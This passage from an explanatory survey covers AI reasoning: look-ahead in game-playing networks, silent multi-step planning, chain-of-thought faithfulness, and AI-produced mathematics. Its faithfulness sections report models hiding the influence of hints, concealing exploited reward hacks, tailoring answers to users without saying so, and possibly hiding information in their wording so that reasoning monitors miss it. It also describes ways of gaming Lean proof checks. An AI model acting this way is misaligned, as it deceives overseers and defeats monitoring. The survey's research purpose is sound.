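Leela's activations are organized by square, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. For each puzzle they made a second version with a small change, such as an extra piece, that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied one square's activations from the altered puzzle into Leela's calculation for the original. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to lowering the best move's probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered squares and the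 square where the first move would land, which matter for obvious reasons, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also trained a probe, a small program that predicts something from a network's activations. It predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. A probe can be misleading if it learns to work out the answer itself, so they trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. That probe reached only 15%, so most of the information must have come from Leela's training.

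Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so their results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions. They also followed only one sequence of moves per puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that Leela does compare alternatives and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though both abilities depended heavily on the position.

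A network can also find the right move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have played if its calculation had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests still detected look-ahead in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

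Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. They changed the activations near the end of the network so that Leela gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The researchers can't say exactly how the network implements the preference, but the experiment is strong evidence that the network sometimes computes the right answer and still gives a wrong one.

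Other researchers have studied the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, in which one bad push can make a level impossible because the player can't pull boxes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an internal plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. During that time the network sometimes moved in circles, which gave it more computation before it had to commit. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that showing such a network the opening position ten times before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%.

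A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so it builds its 50-step plan over more than one pass, unlike Leela, which uses a single pass. It can also adapt its plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which a Sokoban-playing agent changed its internal plan when a better route became available, and others in which it failed to.

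### Combining facts in one pass

Gurnee and colleagues tested more systematically whether language models combine facts without writing anything down. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model's activations make it more likely to output, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated

*J* = average of (change in final-layer activations ÷ small change in this layer's activations)

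over a thousand texts. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves the model's general tendency to put a concept into words. Applied to new activations, the lens gives a ranked list of words.

The researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that each required two facts, picking the replacement at random from the same category. The swap made the predicted new answer the top one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

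The model seems to have used the animal to find the number, because exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers. If the swap had worked only because the "spider" pattern already contained a trace of "8", the two exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

To solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 has to take two hidden steps, computing 21 and then 42, before it reaches 49. All three numbers rose in the lens's ranking through successive layers and reached the top in that order.

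In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens patterns at every position across a range of layers. They kept patterns for words the model was about to output, so that the removal would mainly affect unspoken steps. Sonnet 4.5 had answered nearly all the two-fact questions correctly, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when they removed patterns across the widest range of layers. Its scores on judging the sentiment of a text and on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately, as we would expect if written steps replace work that the activations would otherwise do.

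The unmodified model's near-perfect score is on short factual questions, so it doesn't show how well models combine obscure facts or longer chains of facts. The lens also represents only single-token concepts, which may explain some of the failed swaps. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, though *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, describes reproducing a small example on an open model.

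### How many steps a model can plan silently

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far unwritten planning can go with a task that leaves no room for recall. The model reads a list of links between numbered points. The links form several branches of equal length that meet only at the starting point, and the model has to name the first point on the way to a target at the end of one branch. Here is a small invented example:

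```
Links: 1-8, 2-9, 7-5, 9-4, 7-2, 5-1
Start: 7    Target: 8
```

The answer is 5, because 8 connects to 1, 1 connects to 5, and 5 connects to the start. The point numbers and the order of the links are random, and the two branches look alike near the start. So the model has to trace a whole branch, here three steps long, to do better than guessing. Xu and colleagues allowed no written working and turned off GPT-5.4's separate reasoning.

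With *k* branches, a model that guesses among the points next to the start is right 1/*k* of the time, so the researchers converted accuracy into a score they call skill:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

A skill score of 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect accuracy. The tests used between two and ten branches, and a model received credit for a given depth if its skill was clearly above chance for at least one number of branches.

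| Model | Without examples | With three solved examples | After training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | 4 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 steps | 7 steps | not available |

The researchers could still detect some planning at these depths, but the models were not necessarily reliable there. With solved examples, GPT-5.4's average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. The limits are also less sharp than they appear in the table, because the test for beating chance was very strict and the OpenAI models answered only 100 questions per setting. Without examples, GPT-5.4 failed this test at six steps, even though its scores there amount to about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 expected from guessing.

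Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models hardly plan any deeper, but this understates the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Without examples, average skill at four steps rose from about 0.22 to 0.86, and with examples the maximum depth rose from four steps to seven. Seven steps is still few for a model that can carry out thousands in writing.

The researchers trained each model on problems with a fixed number of steps and gave it only the final answers. The best models they could train learned to solve five-step problems, but when trained on six, seven or eight steps, they only guessed. Yet models trained on five steps could solve some eight-step problems. (One of the paper's detailed results implies nine for GPT-4o.) So they could carry out longer plans than they could learn directly. This is probably because training on final answers gives a model that has learned only part of the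 method no sign that it is on the right track.

Other ways of training removed much of the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues taught language models to write out the path backwards from the target, the models learned to solve 20-step problems in about 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps in a single pass after training on a mixture of short and long problems. The ceiling therefore mainly limits what a model discovers from final answers, rather than what a transformer can compute. The ceiling measured for GPT-4o may also be somewhat too low, because cost limited its training to 100 problems, while the open models had 2,000 or 10,000.

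Xu and colleagues think their results support monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning, since a model that can't plan far ahead silently has to write complicated plans down. Their conclusion is reasonable for current models on tasks like this one, but it depends on how developers train them. In one of their experiments, a tiny transformer first learned to write out the whole path, and the researchers then removed the written steps from its training one at a time. With two branches, it could eventually plan six steps silently, twice as many as it had learned from final answers alone.

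## Whether a system's explanation matches how it reached its answer

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, its explanation was plausible but probably not faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, if a developer trains a separate program to imitate the reasons people give for a classifier's decisions, the program will learn to write convincing reasons, but they need not reflect how the classifier decides.

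### Changing one fact

Researchers usually can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they change one fact in the question. If the answer changes, that fact probably mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a moral dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. By that principle, the car should still go straight if the men and women are swapped, but when the researchers did this, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. The sex of the pedestrians had apparently affected its choice, and its explanation did not mention this. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

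The original explanation fitted the original answer, so checking that the two agree, as researchers did with the rules that models stated for grid puzzles, can't detect this kind of failure. Testing an explanation by altering a fact has its own weaknesses. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single changed answer may be due to chance, and an explanation that includes the altered fact may still leave out others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no gold standard for faithfulness, so all existing measures are proxies.

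### Hints that change the answer

The best-known experiments add a misleading hint to the question, as Miles Turpin and colleagues did in 2023, before reasoning models existed. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the hints Turpin's team used included an answer suggested by a supposed expert and a pattern in the position of the correct options. The hints systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

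*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. Reinforcement learning on final answers increased disclosure only modestly before levelling off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

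Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the model had relied on the hint.

| Hint | How often the working acknowledged an influential hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
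| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| This option comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more faithful. R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed since.

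The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. A second method, which searched for characteristic phrases and used other models only when it found none, put disclosure of the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The models probably mentioned the professor nearly every time, so the result depends on whether a mention is enough or the working must also show that the professor's opinion decided the answer. Some of the failures may also be false alarms, because a model that changed its answer for another reason would sometimes pick the hinted option by coincidence and have no influence to disclose.

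People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their working but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that their instructions were only to select an option, so there was little reason to discuss the hint in the reply.

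Models also give unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions that contain no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

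### Preferences that arrive through a tool

A hint in the user's message is relatively easy to notice, but AI systems that act for a user also read emails, files and search results, which may reveal what the user would like to hear. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models disclose the influence of such material. The 15 models with public weights included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

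One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model received either a short summary of the user's politics or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which it had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When an answer agreed with the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

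All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when the text came through a tool rather than in the user's message. The drop for text from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce this drop.

The answers agreed with the user's preference only 43–58% of the time, depending on the condition. Each question had two sides, so some of the agreement may have been coincidence, which makes the absolute disclosure rates uncertain. But coincidence doesn't easily explain the difference between the message and the tool, because the text was identical. A monitor that works well when a user states a preference openly may therefore miss the same influence when it comes from a retrieved file.

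### Using explanations to predict behaviour

Hint experiments become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores a hint has no influence to disclose. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. The observer, another language model, makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

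gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations of moral choices helped least, with an average gain of 6%. Between 5% and 15% of each model's explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, as in the case of the swerving car.

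An explanation might help only because it sensibly explains why anyone would give that answer. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 3 points for the other families. Models' explanations therefore seem to contain some information about their own decisions that other models' explanations lack, but most of the gain doesn't depend on it.

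### Training on the wrong working

Written reasoning makes models more accurate. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is because of the content of the steps. They trained small models on working that had nothing to do with the problem. The team included Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, who thinks reasoning models perform approximate retrieval.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The intermediate steps in the training text came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore. At each step, it picks the cell with the smallest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. The training text recorded every cell that A\* added to the list or finished exploring, and then gave the path. Because A\* follows exact rules, a program could check every intermediate step a model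 wrote, which is hardly possible with reasoning in ordinary English.

The researchers trained one model on paths alone, one on correct working followed by the path, and one on working from a different maze followed by the correct path. Each model saw 500,000 mazes. These are the results on 1,000 new mazes of the same kind:

| Training text | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with valid working |
|---|---|---|
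| Path only | 10.0% | none written |
| Correct working, then path | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Working from another maze, then path | 83.3% | 0% |

Training on irrelevant working helped at least as much as training on correct working. On mazes with loops, a model trained on working that did not match the maze solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for one trained on correct working. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised the latter model's score to 89.1% too, but the share of its correct solutions with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

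These results show that written working can improve accuracy without describing how the model solves the problem. The extra passes through the network may be part of the reason, as in the experiment that replaced reasoning steps with dots. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that models may benefit just from a consistent pattern in their training text. Consistent with this, accuracy in a smaller experiment fell when the researchers swapped some of the working but recovered as they approached swapping all of it.

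These results don't show that the working of commercial models is meaningless, and Valmeekam and colleagues don't claim that it is. Their models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. A model trained on irrelevant working will write irrelevant working, whereas commercial models learn from human texts in which the steps usually bear on the conclusion. However, the team found broadly similar results when it retrained Qwen3 8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary language. For critical uses, the team recommends having an independent program check the answer instead of relying on the working.

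### When the answer depends on the working

Defenders of reading chains of thought reply that when a problem takes more consecutive steps than a model can carry out in one pass, the written reasoning must contain something the answer depends on.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this argument. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation that a model can do without passing through readable text, counted in simple operations. As with the depth of a circuit, operations that happen at the same time don't add to it. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, reading *T* tokens, the researchers calculated an upper limit of

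11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

At the model's maximum text length, this limit is 11,662 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, whereas each token the model writes allows another full pass through the model. The limit counts elementary arithmetic operations rather than steps in an argument, and the true depth may be lower, so it can't be used to tell which problems the model must work out in writing. Xu and colleagues' tests, in which GPT-5.4 could plan up to seven steps without writing anything out, are a better guide to what a current model can do.

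The argument also depends on the model's design. A recurrent network that carries hidden information from one token to the next can perform longer hidden calculations as the text gets longer. A model with a permanent memory that people can't read has no such limit.

The maze results are compatible with the necessity argument, which applies only to problems that a model can't solve without using its working. Mismatched working contained no information about the maze being solved, so the model must have found the path without it. The model may have been able to do this because each move it wrote gave it a new position to continue from.

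Experiments that alter a model's written reasoning provide some evidence that the model uses it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated when a model had settled on an answer, then tested the effect of replacing the steps it wrote afterwards. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, no more than would be expected by chance. Replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps reduced accuracy more. Some steps therefore seem to affect the answer, while those written after the model has settled on it seem to have little effect, even though they look like reasoning.

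In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short Claude models' reasoning and inserted mistakes into it. According to Young, the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task. We would expect this if models rely on their reasoning mainly when they can't solve the problem without it, but differences between tasks could have other causes. A better test would corrupt the reasoning on problems that differ only in how many consecutive steps they need.

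### Why people can still misread it

Even if an answer depends on the model's written reasoning, the words may not mean what they appear to mean. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three kinds of unfaithful reasoning. A model may settle on an answer and then construct reasons for it. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in the choice or order of words, so that the text seems to be about something else.

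Each problem needs its own test. Researchers can use hints to expose reasons invented after the fact, and alter steps to see whether their content matters. To look for hidden information, they can paraphrase the working and let the model continue. If accuracy falls even though the meaning seems unchanged, the exact wording contributed something a reader couldn't see. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests. They also quote OpenAI's September 2026 report that GPT-6 Astra's working is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of OpenAI's earlier models.

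Training can also make a model's written reasoning unreadable. Redwood Research points out that its measure of hidden computation would not detect this, because the measure depends mainly on the model's design. A low score means that a long calculation has to pass through written tokens, but people may not be able to understand those tokens.

Readers can misjudge a model's reasoning even when the language is clear. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in models' reasoning complained that it was long and repetitive, and had trouble following it when the model corrected itself or changed direction. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers who agreed with a model's answer were less likely to examine the reasoning and tended to trust it even when it was flawed.

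People may also prefer a tidier text to the original. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed different groups of readers DeepSeek-R1's raw working, summaries of it, or explanations written afterwards. Readers rated whether the reasoning was free of major gaps, giving the raw working 3.33, the summaries 4.54 and the later explanations 4.26. The paper calls this "faithfulness", but readers could not know how R1 had reached its answers, so they could judge only how plausible each text was. A summary may seem more complete because it leaves out false starts and changes of direction.

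## Results in research mathematics

Readers can check a mathematical proof without knowing how its author found it, so an unfaithful chain of thought does no harm if the proof is correct. But small error rates add up in a long proof, as they do in a long puzzle, and one false step can invalidate the rest. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single wrong sign.

### What a proof assistant checks

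Lean is a proof assistant and programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from a few axioms and from results it has already accepted. A shared library, Mathlib, supplies standard definitions and theorems. A model can make thousands of mistakes while searching for a proof, as long as the kernel accepts the final version.

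Lean proofs can be very long because the author has to derive any result that Mathlib lacks. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalized (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

A Lean file can compile without settling the question its author claims to have settled. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after checking four things:

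- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, which guards against a bug in Lean's own kernel.

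Checking that a Lean statement matches the original question depends on human judgement. Lean's conventions can differ from ordinary ones (for natural numbers, it evaluates 3 − 5 as 0), so a careless translation can change what a theorem means. The original question can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes an AI agent's work on a question about the "density" of a set of numbers. The agent disproved one reading of the question and proved another, and a third remains open.

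The third check matters especially when a model has an incentive to pass by any means. It could redefine a term in the statement, add the conclusion as an axiom, or use `sorry`, a placeholder for an unproved step. Comparator, one of the tools used on the Riemann proof, rejects all three. But no checker can determine whether a proof contains a new idea or help people understand it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, and he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

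### The rise on FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Models can run Python code, and they submit a number or formula that a program compares with the known answer. Grading only final answers avoids the difficulty of checking proofs. The hardest problems, Tier 4, are research-level and can take a specialist days.

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), puts the best score at the launch in July 2025 at about 5%, and GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 at 97.6%. These are some of the scores in between:

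| Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | revised | 97.6% |

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision, made before the last of these scores, corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Two of those are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 of the 41 private problems were solved. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last remaining problem that no AI system had solved.

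The revision can't explain most of the rise. Even if no model could have been marked right on any of the 19 faulty problems, the two or three correct answers behind the 5% score would be about a tenth of the sound problems. The revision could matter more for the last jump, since GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers might have been about 60% of the sound problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records that the token limit rose tenfold in November 2025, which may have helped later models.

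OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, which is a reasonable cause for suspicion about its models' scores. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the 20 problems OpenAI couldn't see, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of the other 28. A bigger limitation of the benchmark is that a model can sometimes find the right answer by calculating small cases and guessing the pattern, without being able to prove it.

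### Sixty-eight open problems

A model can't recall a published solution to an open problem, because none exists. Testing on open problems therefore rules out the simplest form of contamination more firmly than changing the names and numbers in school problems does, but the problems must first be shown to be open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, explained that "open" in the catalogue meant that he personally knew of no solution.

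AI systems solved some open problems in 2026, but the companies behind them seldom disclosed how many other problems they had tried, what the attempts cost or how much people had helped. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom selected 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that would each merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

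GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 settled none. The whole Astra run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled three more, but all its attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of the three extra solutions answered a question that Erdős dated to 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different total. Continuing to double gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works by using matrices to construct sets whose largest number is a smaller and smaller fraction of 2ⁿ. Bloom later rewrote the argument using lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which he found more natural. The solution didn't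 count towards the benchmark score because it cost $405.

The gap between 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems has several causes. The author of a Tier 4 problem already knows the answer, while Bloom chose conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle, often for decades. The Erdős test also requires a formal proof, so a model that finds a correct argument but runs out of money while translating it into Lean scores nothing. The 3% therefore probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, though we can't tell by how much.

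The score also became outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Those solutions weren't subject to the $300 limit, so they don't show what the benchmark score would be now.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

One proof from July 2026, of the cycle double cover conjecture, is short enough to follow. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture for about 50 years. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a closed loop of edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would cut off part of the graph. The conjecture says that any graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles in which every edge belongs to exactly two cycles. In a cube, for example, the boundaries of the six faces form such a collection.

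OpenAI gave the problem to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* shows that people gave the model much guidance on how to search, but no outline of a proof. They told it to assume that the conjecture was true, which kept it from looking for a counterexample. They let it run 64 agents at once, told it to keep the agents' early work independent so that they wouldn't all follow one attractive idea, and listed typical errors for other agents to look for. The prompt mentioned "flow formulations", the family of ideas that worked, but only in a long list of possible approaches.

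In the work covered by Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt organized the search and the checking, and also told the AI not to give up. The article understates the prompt by saying that this last instruction was all it took. Nobody has reported which parts of the prompt were necessary.

OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is three pages long and starts from two known results. First, it's enough to prove the conjecture for graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every point. Second, we can label the edges of such a graph with three-digit binary strings, never 000, so that the labels at each point add up to 000. For example, the labels at one point might be 001, 010 and 011, since we add digit by digit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0.

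The key step replaces each label with a pair of strings that add up to it:

| Edge label | Pair of strings |
|---|---|
| 001 | 000 and 001 |
| 010 | 001 and 011 |
| 011 | 000 and 011 |

Each string in the right-hand column appears twice. If each string appears either twice or not at all at every point of the graph, then the edges carrying any one string form separate cycles, because a path that enters a point along one of these edges can leave along exactly one other. Every edge carries two strings, so it belongs to exactly two cycles, as the conjecture requires.

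The choices made at an edge's two ends may give it different pairs. However, adding the same string to everything at one point doesn't disturb the pattern there, so the proof looks for a string to add at each point to make all the pairs agree. This gives a system of linear equations, and the last part of the proof shows that it always has a solution. A solution could fail to exist only if a certain sum were 1, but that sum counts each relevant edge once from each end, and in this arithmetic 1 + 1 = 0, so the sum is 0.

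The proof combines familiar tools in a way that mathematicians had evidently missed. The model took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The same article says that Bloom praised the proof but criticized its lack of citations. One expert's praise is weaker evidence than a Lean proof or a referee's report, but this proof is three pages of linear algebra that any graph theorist can check. The missing citations make it harder to tell how much of the argument is new.

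### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

Most of OpenAI's later results are much harder to check by hand. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, claims to solve one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI claims to prove that a smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the proof covers two of the institute's four versions of the problem, and that up to 10,000 agents worked on it for about 88 hours.

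OpenAI released a Lean version with the paper. Later in September, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. As of December 2026, the certificate that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued in November covers only the Riemann hypothesis, not this proof. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize even for the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

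The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute affects how strongly the proof supports the claim that the model found the argument independently, but not whether the proof is correct.

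On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released their own paper claiming that a flow can break down without any outside force. This separate claim is less well established, since Hindustan Times reports that nobody outside the team had checked it and that a numerical certificate it depends on was still unpublished.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A sign error came to light within a day or so of the release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, and that OpenAI also revised 14 more. OpenAI says its own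 audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals out of 722 are a poor guide to the error rate, because experts have had little time to read the rest and many find the writing hard to follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop.

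One of the October papers claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. The November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which is about where these zeros lie, implies that the claim is true, but the October paper's argument could still contain a mistake.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing for about 9% of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show the limits of its ability.

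### Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning

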